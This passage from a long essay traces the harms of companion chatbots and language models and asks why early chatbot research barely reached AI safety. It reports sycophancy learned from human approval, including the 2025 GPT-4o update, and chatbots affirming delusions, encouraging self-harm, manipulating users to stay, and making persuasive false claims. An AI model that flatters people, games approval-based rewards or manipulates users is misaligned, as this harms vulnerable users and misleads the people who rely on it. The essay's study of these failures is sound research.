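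In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model. Users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers, then withdrew it in early 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) collects some of their messages. One person wrote, "I am in full grief mode today," and regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found similar comments in Japanese, including one from a person who had cried all morning.

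These studies relied on online posts, and people who did not mind the change had little reason to post, so the studies cannot show what share of users grieved. They do show that those who grieved were attached to a particular version of the program, since ChatGPT was still available. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", though its title implies that the models had not become less empathetic.

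Saving a copy, as Bryson suggested, would not have helped these users, because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. Her rule that builders should consider users' feelings fits the case better, but it conflicts with safety if the agent itself does harm. Some lawsuits blame GPT-4o's flattery for suicides, and a company may need to withdraw a model because its users are so attached to it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) studied online communities of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. People who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. Those who thought the change might be reversed kept trying to repair the companion. Bringing a model back for a few months could prolong distress for some people, although it gave others time to prepare. The study found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for its companions, 25 years after Bryson had asked builders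 to plan for one.

The warning has proved correct. Bryson was right about the mechanism, including the point about labels, since these users knew they were talking to software.

### Whether disclosure helps

Disclosure was the most popular remedy among the early critics, and lawmakers have taken it up. California's SB 1001, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the law, so ELLEgirlBuddy, which said it was a bot, could still have told girls that it loved them. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, supported the law but doubted that transparency alone would be enough in the long run, citing the objection that disclosure leaves users to understand the information and protect themselves.

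A newer California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion is human, its operator must make clear that it is not. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the companion is artificial and that they should take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users of any age, also at least every three hours, that the companion is not human. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

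Rauh and colleagues found that Linky sends users many unrequested messages, some from other people and some from AI characters, without clearly marking which are which. Disclosure would still help here, as it would have helped Barry in 1992.

Telling users that they are talking to an AI does much less to limit attachment. Everyone who talked to Jessie knew that it was an AI companion. Of those who kept typing after one of its manipulative replies, 43 percent answered politely, and one told it, "You have been more than enough". In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), students said that AI did not really understand complex human experiences, yet they told it things they would not have felt safe telling their partners. People may prefer to make some confessions to a listener that is not a person. The mourning for GPT-4o is strong evidence against Foner's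 view that the risk vanishes once a user learns that they are talking to a machine.

None of these studies compared people who got regular reminders with people who did not, so the reminders in the new laws may have some effect. They might prompt a teenager to stop for the night, but they might also upset someone who has nobody else to talk to. A state that requires reminders could test these effects by having companies vary how often the reminders appear and measure what users do next.

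Bryson's fuller label had to state that a companion's apparent feelings were there for the user's benefit, which would be false for a companion that begs a user not to cancel a subscription. The laws in California and New York require companies to disclose that a companion is an AI, but they don't require companies to explain why it tells users it will miss them.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Utah has gone further with mental health chatbots, removing one motive for exploiting their users. According to The Capitol Forum, its law forbids these chatbots from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, unless the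 advertisement is for the chatbot itself.

### Predictions that failed or remain open

Shneiderman's prediction that conversation would not be the future of computing is not borne out, as the popularity of ChatGPT shows.

Hardly anyone has tested Weizenbaum's and Lanier's warnings about how machines would change people's view of themselves, so they remain unresolved. The recent trials measured loneliness, dependence and social contact, and a person could score well on all three while still changing in the way either man feared. De Angeli and Brahnam's warning that abuse of bots would spread to people is also unresolved.

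Wilks made the hopeful prediction that an artificial companion would become essential to old people's health. This remains undecided, because the trials of ChatGPT recruited adults in general and loneliness is only one part of health. Turkle's opposite fear, that such machines would become an excuse to provide less human care, is also undecided.

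## Harms these communities neglected

Some harms recorded since 2023 hardly appear in the early literature. Plaintiffs have alleged in lawsuits that chatbots encouraged suicide, psychiatrists have treated patients whose chatbots agreed with their delusions, and OpenAI unintentionally trained a model to flatter people.

A harm may be missing from these communities' writing because a program with scripted replies could not cause it, and builders deserve no blame for that. They deserve some blame if they had the facts to foresee the harm but did not, and more if they noticed it and moved on to something else. It is hard to prove that nobody wrote about a harm, so the fairest approach is to look for whoever came closest to describing it.

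### Encouragement of self-harm

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son killed himself because of long, intimate conversations with the app's characters (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company argued that the First Amendment protected it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned defects such as missing age checks, but not where it concerned ideas the characters expressed (Moen, 2026, *ai chatbot lawsuits*).

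Garcia and three other families settled, and their cases ended in October 2026 without a ruling on whether the app had caused harm. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory trouble. By 25 October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

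OpenAI faces many more cases. Eight states filed complaints on 14 October, four months after a similar suit by Florida (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though the chatbot had assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the protections did not work as intended.

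A San Francisco judge is also handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics and helped Mathias schedule posts to appear after his death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the strict rules on defective products.

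Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI is closer to the early cases. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports the claim that a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards. The early chatbot ELLEgirlBuddy also talked to girls about body image, but people wrote its lines in advance.

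These are all allegations, and lawyers naturally quote the worst parts of long conversations. Even a complete log could not show whether someone would have survived if they had never used the chatbot.

OpenAI has published better evidence of how often users discuss suicide with a chatbot. The company estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025). With more than 800 million weekly users, that was over a million people a week. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them suicidal, because about one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and any service of this size would receive messages from many of them.

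OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped improve the model. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of suicide-related answers that followed its rules rose from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had admitted that safeguards could break down in long conversations, and the company later worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. Scripted bots did not have this weakness, because their rules worked the same way however long a conversation lasted.

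A scripted bot could fail a suicidal user badly. ELIZA's published therapist script had a rule for sentences beginning "I want". Anyone who applied it in 1966 could have seen that "I want to die" might produce "What would it mean to you if you got to die". A.L.I.C.E. would have replied to "I need help" with a request to put it in the form of a question.

The menus in Timothy Bickmore's exercise adviser prevented such replies, but a user in danger had no effective way to say so unless the writers had provided a phrase for it. The 2025 trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot instead let users converse freely, with staff ready to step in.

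Medical researchers recognized early that people would tell a computer about suicidal thoughts and that a health program needed a plan for responding. *A Computer Interview for Suicide-Risk Prediction* (Greist, Gustafson and colleagues, 1973) described a program that asked psychiatric patients about suicidal thoughts. *Health Dialog Systems for Patients and Consumers* (Bickmore and Giorgino, 2006) pointed out that patients might turn to a health dialog system in an emergency.

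The companies had less excuse. SmarterChild had more than a million users a week in 2002, many of them teenagers. If suicide came up a tenth as often as it does with ChatGPT, about 150 users a week would have raised it. ActiveBuddy's staff read logs and wrote clever answers to swearing, but the company's published results do not mention users in danger. That was a failure of foresight, since the company already had the conversations, but nobody could fairly have expected it to foresee a program that discusses death with a boy for weeks and adapts to his taste in philosophy.

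### Reinforced delusions

Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened the delusions he described to it. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had warned in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might do this to people prone to psychosis.

Doctors have since described such cases in detail. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs, in which the chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. But she was also taking a prescription stimulant and had slept very little, and both can contribute to psychosis.

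Østergaard's group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. It could also be lower, because becoming psychotic may lead someone to talk to a chatbot more, and neither case reports nor record searches can distinguish this from harm caused by the chatbot.

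Tests on the models themselves give clearer evidence that they will agree with a delusion, though these tests don't measure what that agreement does to a patient. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, tested eight language models on 16 prepared conversations, each with 12 messages from an imaginary user who was becoming deluded. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and offered help in only about a third of the places where they should have. OpenAI found something similar in its own model, which followed the company's rules on only 27 percent of psychosis-related test prompts before the 2025 update and on 92 percent afterwards.

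In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to ELIZA could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant the delusion that the program understood them. The recent cases do not bear out his warning, because they involve programs that confirm a user's delusions about other things, such as a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

In 1972, researchers connected PARRY, Kenneth Colby's simulated paranoid patient, to a version of ELIZA's therapist over the ARPANET. PARRY was programmed to say that gangsters were after him, and the therapist program could only ask him to say more, with no means of doubting him. People enjoyed the transcript as a joke without noticing that it also showed how an automatic listener would respond to a real paranoid patient. Colby knew a great deal about paranoia and wanted to offer computer therapy in psychiatric hospitals,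 so he was well placed to ask whether constant, uncritical questions might make some patients worse. But his dispute with Weizenbaum was about dignity and the shortage of therapists.

This was a minor oversight. A program that only asks questions lets a deluded person talk, whereas a language model can supply new evidence for the delusion, explain away objections to it and give it a name. No scripted program could do that for a belief its programmers had not anticipated.

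### Sycophancy learned from approval

Agreement with delusions may be an extreme form of sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Developers do not have to want a sycophantic model to get one. A common method of training works as follows:

1. People compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one, or users click thumbs up or thumbs down.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
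3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces answers with higher scores.
4. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model gives extra points for agreement, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

A slight preference for agreement among the people who judge a chatbot's answers can make it agree with users much more often. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people pick that one 55 percent of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the agreeable answer scores about 0.2 higher. Ideal training would multiply the odds of that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a number that limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and the chatbot at first gave the two answers equally often, after training it would give the agreeable one about 88 percent of the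 time.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) found in real data that an answer matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would choose it.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it praise bad ideas and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It said the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but its scores looked good, users in a small trial liked it, and none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The states now suing OpenAI treat sycophancy as evidence that the company was trying to make people dependent. The rollback fits better with an accident, but a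 company that relies on users' approval will keep having such accidents unless it measures something else.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a version that took their side or one that did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again, so asking users to rate answers will not catch the problem. The experiment measured what people said they would do after one conversation, so it does not show that their relationships suffered.

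The early literature contained nearly everything needed to predict that chatbots would become sycophantic. In *Silicon Sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. Some were told that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played, yet they enjoyed it and liked the computer about as much as people who thought they had earned it. Three years later Cobot, a software agent in the text-based virtual world LambdaMOO, learned from rewards that residents gave it. Anyone who knew both results could have inferred that a program able to flatter people would learn to do so if it learned from their approval.

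Yorick Wilks wanted an artificial companion to judge itself by how happy its owner sounded, but he did not see that such a program would do well by telling people what they wanted to hear. Cobot's builders had a fair excuse for missing this problem, because none of Cobot's nine actions was a compliment. Wilks had less excuse, and his was the clearest failure of foresight of all, because seeing the problem required no guess about future technology beyond the companion he was planning.

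### Chatbots that mistreat their users

The workshops on abuse in 2005 and 2006 had studied people who insulted chatbots. In *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied harmful behaviour by the companion chatbot Replika. They collected 35,390 excerpts of Replika conversations that 10,149 people had posted on an online forum between 2017 and 2023, and judged 10,314 of them, or 29.3 percent, to contain such behaviour.

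| Behaviour | Excerpts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | Continuing sexual advances after the user said stop |
| Breaking the rules of a relationship | 2,676 | Changing the subject when a user's daughter had been bullied |
| False information | 1,931 | Calling the French Open a golf tournament |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | Telling a user "You're a failure" |
| Encouraging self-harm or drug use | 772 | Wishing a user well after they mentioned dying |
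| Invading privacy | 424 | Describing the use of a hidden camera in someone's house |

The study cannot show that Replika behaved badly in 29 percent of its conversations, because users chose what to post and shocking replies make better posts. Some users had provoked Replika, and in one popular game they handed it an imaginary weapon to see what it would do. People labelled only 2,000 of the excerpts, and GPT-4o labelled the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, which is acceptable but leaves room for many mistakes.

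The numbers are better evidence of what kinds of mistreatment occur. The most common form of harassment was sexual misconduct, with 1,678 excerpts. Some came from users who wanted only a friend, and Zhang and colleagues report that some users who received these advances were underage. Another 639 excerpts showed controlling behavior by Replika, such as advising a user to leave work early to spend more time with it. Companion apps give similarly clingy replies when users try to say goodbye.

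Scripted chatbots could cause some of these harms. A.L.I.C.E. might have made a mistake like answering news of a bullied child with a remark about Monday. Jason Hutchens made HeX rude on purpose to win the Loebner Prize. Rollo Carpenter had to filter the obscenities that Jabberwacky picked up from users, so he and Antonella De Angeli knew that a program that learns from people can repeat their abuse to others.

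De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam mentioned harm to users in their call for articles but set it aside in their own studies. This was understandable in 2006, when users typed the worst abuse and a designer could delete a bot's offensive line once somebody found it. It was still a failure, because these researchers had the logs and methods to study both sides of the conversation. If they had also counted the harmful things bots said to users, later designers would have had a baseline.

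### Fluent falsehood and persuasion

Replika made false statements, including that the Earth is flat. Few people will believe that because a companion chatbot said it, but a more capable model can argue for a false claim much better.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model and rated it again. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The models persuaded people mainly by including many factual claims in their messages, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate.

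The participants had agreed to read what the model wrote. Outside an experiment, most people would close the chat window, so a campaign would probably have smaller effects. But the model can hold many of these conversations at once, without breaks.

Researchers at Stanford had foreseen that computers could persuade people at scale. In his 2003 book *Persuasive Technology*, B. J. Fogg, who had studied flattery with Clifford Nass, wrote that computers are more persistent than human persuaders, can handle more data, and can reach many more people once somebody has written the program. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999) that designers must never misinform people to persuade them. Bickmore and Rosalind Picard also warned that relational agents might manipulate their users. The early communities did not neglect persuasion, although most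 chatbot builders took no notice of the Stanford rules.

Early builders neglected the harm of fluent but false statements, for good reason. If a scripted bot said something false, a person had usually typed it in, and checking the script would reveal it. MegaHAL could produce sentences that nobody had written, but they were mostly too odd to fool anyone for long. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule assumes that the designer knows what the program will say. A developer who trains a language model to persuade may never ask it to lie, and may not find out that it has lied until someone checks its claims.

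## Why AI safety research inherited so little from this work

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field began to take shape around 2000, when A.L.I.C.E. first won the Loebner Prize, and has grown quickly since 2016. Its researchers now study flattery, deception and manipulation by language models, so they might be expected to see the people who built and criticised early chatbots as predecessors. Reference lists are an imperfect way to check this, because researchers read work they do not cite, but someone missing from several long lists probably had little influence on the people who compiled them.

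### Whom the landmark documents cite

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems. Four were to stop machines from causing side effects, exploiting flaws in their measure of success, taking dangerous risks while learning and failing in unfamiliar conditions. The fifth was to enable people to supervise a machine when checking its work takes a lot of time or money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes this list as commonly cited.

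Two later documents deal directly with programs that talk. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) catalogues possible harms and includes a section on users who trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) discusses what happens when an AI assistant becomes part of someone's daily life. The table lists the main citations of people from the early cases.

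| Document | Person cited | Subject of the cited work |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Weld and Etzioni | Rules against harmful side effects (1994) |
| | Stone, who helped build Cobot | Carrying over what a program has learned to a new task |
| *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* | Bickmore | Medical advice from Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant (2018) |
| | Zdenek | Virtual women in online customer service (2007) |
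| | Scassellati | A robot that behaved like an infant (2000) |
| | Bryson, Cassell, Etzioni, Floridi | Bias in word statistics; teaching software; AI's use of computing power; recommender systems |
| *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | Nass | People's social responses to computers (1993, 1994) |
| | Turkle | Authenticity and digital companions (2007); artificial intimacy (2018) |
| | Bryson, Floridi, Horvitz | Malicious use of AI; auditing language models; regulating the most advanced models |

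Weidinger and colleagues do not cite Weizenbaum, Colby, Foner, Reeves, Nass, Turkle, Kerr, De Angeli, Brahnam or Wilks. Gabriel and colleagues do not cite Weizenbaum, Wilks, Bickmore or Brahnam. But several people from the early cases were still active and well known to safety researchers. Joanna Bryson and Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, both co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use. Safety researchers cited Bryson on misuse and bias, but not on companions.

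Some of the early ideas appear in these documents with newer sources. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment to explain that people respond socially to a humanlike chatbot even when they know it is not human, which Reeves and Nass had found in the 1990s. That experiment is the only evidence in the paper's summary table for the risk that users will rely too heavily on a humanlike system. Weidinger and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper when they warn that a humanlike agent may draw blame away from its developers, as Ben Shneiderman had argued in 1997. Gabriel and colleagues warn that people may suffer if a company withdraws an assistant they are attached to. Bryson had proposed a "right to autosave" for this reason in 2000, but they instead cite news stories about owners mourning a robot in 2019 and Replika users upset by an update in 2023.

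This may have made the problems look newer than they were. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues labelled overreliance and the exploitation of users' trust "anticipated" risks that needed further analysis, and called research on how people interact with powerful language agents "sparse". "Sparse" was fair, because the agents were new. But a reader would not learn from the paper that Bickmore and Picard had measured people's bond with a friendly program in 2002, or that ActiveBuddy had already built a business on befriending teenagers.

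"Buddy Bots", an article by Ian Kerr and Marcus Bornfreund, gave the fullest warning about that business, but few scholars in any field have cited it. In April 2026 Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, listed only nine citations. Crossref counts only the references that publishers send it, so the true number is probably higher, but it is still small for an article about 20 years old.

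### Machines that disobey their designers

Early safety researchers mostly studied a different problem, that of systems behaving in ways their designers didn't intend. Amodei and colleagues studied accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. Similarly, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) defines AI safety as the search for technical solutions when a system's behaviour diverges from its designer's intentions. In one of its examples, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns rewards for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

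ELLEgirlBuddy did what its owners wanted, which was to make friends with girls and send them to a magazine's website. By this definition it was safe, even if it harmed a lonely 14-year-old. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety by its concern with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, which excludes scripted chatbots.

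In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues said they were studying practical problems in current systems, and distinguished their work from that of institutes concerned with superintelligent machines. They also listed neighbouring subjects that they left to others: privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy. By "abuse" they meant criminals or armies using AI to attack people, whereas De Angeli and Brahnam had meant users insulting a chatbot. None of the six subjects covers a user who becomes attached to a program.

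The one early warning that Amodei and colleagues cited, a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni, fits this explanation well. They noted that the software robots it discussed planned their actions by a method quite unlike modern machine learning. But a program that deletes its user's files to free disk space is a clear example of a harmful side effect, so the paper was still useful to them.

Amodei and colleagues may also have cited Weld and Etzioni because their paper appeared at one of the main AI conferences, where later researchers were likely to look. But Cobot's builders published at similar conferences, and Amodei and colleagues did not cite Cobot. Two papers are a small sample, and the definitions are stronger evidence because they show what the researchers were looking for. They make this explanation the best supported.

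### Venue, reputation and timing

Much of the early work appeared where few machine learning researchers would have looked. Bickmore, De Angeli and Brahnam published mainly for specialists in human-computer interaction, and Kerr was a legal scholar. This probably contributed to the neglect of "Buddy Bots", but it cannot explain the neglect of Weizenbaum, who described ELIZA in a leading computing journal and then wrote a widely reviewed book. Amodei and colleagues also cited work from outside machine learning, including an article on robotics from the *Maryland Law Review*, several papers on econometrics and the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy. They drew on other fields when their question required it, but they did not need research on friendly chatbots to address it.

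Chatbots also had a poor reputation among AI researchers, as the quarrel over the Loebner Prize had shown, so an ambitious student in the 1990s had good reason to work on something else. This contempt may have lasted long enough to affect safety researchers in 2016, but that is only a guess, which interviews with them could test.

The commercial bots of the early 2000s had mostly disappeared by the time safety research began to grow, so few people who had read the logs of a popular chatbot were still working on one. But chatbots were back in the news in March 2016, when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay to make racist remarks. *Concrete Problems* came out three months later, and none of its 170 references is about Tay. If it didn't discuss a chatbot scandal that had just happened, it probably wouldn't have discussed SmarterChild even if that bot had still been running.

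### Old papers and obsolete programs

Machine learning changes quickly, and its researchers tend to cite recent work. *Concrete Problems* has 170 references, more than half of them from 2014 to 2016. But about 50 are from before 2010, including more than 40 from 1966 to 2009, the years of the early chatbots. The oldest is a 1923 paper on the statistics of agricultural experiments. Weidinger and colleagues cite Andrey Markov's 1913 statistical study of the novel *Eugene Onegin*. The preference for recent work made citing the early builders less likely but did not rule it out.

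Most of the old papers on these lists contain a method or result that later researchers could still use. Markov and Claude Shannon, whom Weidinger and colleagues also cite, studied the probability that one letter or word will follow another, and language models still work with such probabilities. ELIZA's rules for turning "me" into "you" are of no use to someone training a neural network, so an engineer has good reason to skip the technical parts of the early chatbot papers. But what those papers reported about users is still worth reading, because people have changed much less than the programs have.

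### Warnings without experiments

Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments as well as problems. One was to train a speech recognition system on a standard set of recordings and test whether it could estimate how unreliable it became on noisy or accented speech. A researcher with a computer and the recordings could start at once.

Weld and Etzioni wrote rules precise enough for a program to check. Weizenbaum and Kerr offered nothing like this. Testing Kerr's warning would have required ActiveBuddy's private logs, and nobody had a way to measure the change in self-image that Weizenbaum feared.

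If a reusable method mattered, early work that offered one should have lasted better than work that didn't, but the evidence is mixed. Nass ran simple experiments that others could copy, and Gabriel and colleagues cite him. But they also cite Turkle's essay on authenticity, which offers no test. Other researchers could also have copied Bickmore and Picard's trial of Laura, yet none of the three documents cites it. A reusable method may have helped a paper keep getting cited, but it clearly wasn't enough.

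### The split between safety and ethics

Researchers who worry about AI have long belonged to two communities. AI safety researchers have concentrated on systems that escape their designers' control, while AI ethics researchers have concentrated on present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *Concrete Problems* reflects this division, giving fairness a single line and six references. Perhaps the ethics community took up the early warnings and the safety community never heard about them.

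*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines the separation by mapping who writes papers with whom. The study uses co-authorship rather than citations because co-authors must engage fully with each other's research, whereas a citation is a noisy sign of influence. Its network includes only authors with at least two papers, which leaves 4,564 people, or 22 percent of the authors in the dataset, and excludes most newcomers.

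Citations, though noisy, are better evidence than co-authorship of what a research community inherited. Co-authorship is a sensible way to study how two living communities cooperate, but nobody in the 2020s could write a paper with Weizenbaum, who died in 2008.

The split between AI safety and AI ethics seems to explain little. Weidinger and colleagues drew heavily on AI ethics and wrote at length about humanlike chatbots, yet they too left out most of the people who had studied such chatbots. "Buddy Bots" had also gone largely unread for ten years before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The ethics community had taken up few of the early warnings, so at most the split slowed the spread of those few.

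### From Cobot to language models

One early idea did reach the centre of AI safety: training a program on people's approval, as Cobot's builders had done.

Peter Stone links early chatbot work to AI safety research. After helping to build Cobot at AT&T, he moved to the University of Texas, where he and his doctoral student Bradley Knox published a method called TAMER in 2009. In one test, a trainer watched a program play Tetris and pressed keys to show approval or disapproval. Unlike Cobot, which had treated approval as a reward like any other, the program learned to predict the trainer's reactions and chose the move it expected the trainer to like most.

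In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human preferences to train programs to play video games and control simulated robots. People chose between two short clips of the programs' behavior, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. Christiano and Amodei had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, and they saw this as safety research because it let people show a machine a goal they could not write as a formula. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

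The connection with Cobot is loose. The 2017 paper mentions TAMER among earlier experiments with human feedback and describes TAMER's algorithm as less similar to its own. Other researchers had been developing ways to learn from people's preferences for years, so OpenAI could probably have arrived at the same method without Cobot.

Later researchers inherited the method without a warning, partly because Cobot's builders had not given one. Fogg and Nass's evidence about flattery came from a different field, so a researcher who followed the technical papers from Cobot to ChatGPT would not have come across it.

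Safety researchers reached a similar conclusion in their own way. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* explains that a system can succeed by its own measure and still fail to do what its designers wanted. A chatbot that earns approval by flattering people is an example. OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to behave that way, so its flattery counts as an accident even under the narrow definition. That safety research made little use of the earlier work therefore probably mattered less for sycophancy than for attachment, which can harm a user even when the program does exactly what its owner wants.

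### Ideas that arrived by other routes

Of the early criticisms, the criticism of female personas carried over most clearly into AI safety research. Sean Zdenek wrote in 1999 about Julia and its talk of PMS, and in 2007 about the virtual women companies used for customer service. Weidinger and colleagues quote the 2007 article and a 2019 UNESCO report in their discussion of voice assistants. Their section on humanlike chatbots lists three risks, and they classed only harmful stereotypes as already observed. They could do so because researchers had kept studying female personas as the technology changed from chatbots to voice assistants.

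Specialists in human-computer interaction also continued to cite some of the older work. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) classifies wording that makes software seem human. It cites a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human responsibility for what computers do, and probably a later version of Foner's study of Julia.

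Researchers carried other ideas into their later work. Pattie Maes helped run the 2025 trial on ChatGPT and loneliness, Bickmore turned to the safety of voice assistants, and Bryson helped write Britain's principles of robotics. This may be more reliable than passing ideas on in print, since each of them could apply what they had learned to a new product without anyone having to find an old paper, but it depends on particular people staying in the field.

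The influence of this early work on consumer law is harder to trace. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), American state legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills that year, and 16 became law. Several states now require disclosure, which Bryson and others had wanted. But the report presents the bills as a response to growing use, at a time when journalists and researchers were uncovering harm. Nothing in it suggests that legislators had read Kerr, and anyone alarmed by a chatbot that passes for a person might independently think of requiring disclosure.

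The same caution applies to the advice of Gabriel and colleagues. They recommend that an assistant always identify itself as AI and not claim to have thoughts or feelings. They also recommend that it not invent a personal history unless a user has asked for such a persona and there is a good reason for it. Bryson made the first two recommendations in slightly different words in 2000, and Bickmore's group tested invented histories in 2009. Gabriel and colleagues cite Turkle and may owe something to her, but they could have worked out most of this from the companion apps of 2023.

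More importantly, they redefined the problem. They call an assistant misaligned if it favours the user, the developer or society too much, or if it pursues its own goals at people's expense. A bot that serves its developer at its user's expense is therefore misaligned even when it works as designed. ELLEgirlBuddy, which was safe by the definitions of 2016 and 2020, would plausibly be misaligned by this one.

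The field's official summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has widened in the same way. It is a survey for policymakers backed by the European Union, Britain and China. According to the Irish Examiner's *People more lonely and using AI chatbots as companions, says report*, it discusses companion apps with tens of millions of users, some of whom have become emotionally dependent or more lonely. The early papers were no easier to find in 2026 than in 2016, and scripted chatbots were no more useful to engineers. But by then a great many people were using companions and some had come to harm, which probably did more than any of the old warnings to bring the subject into AI safety.
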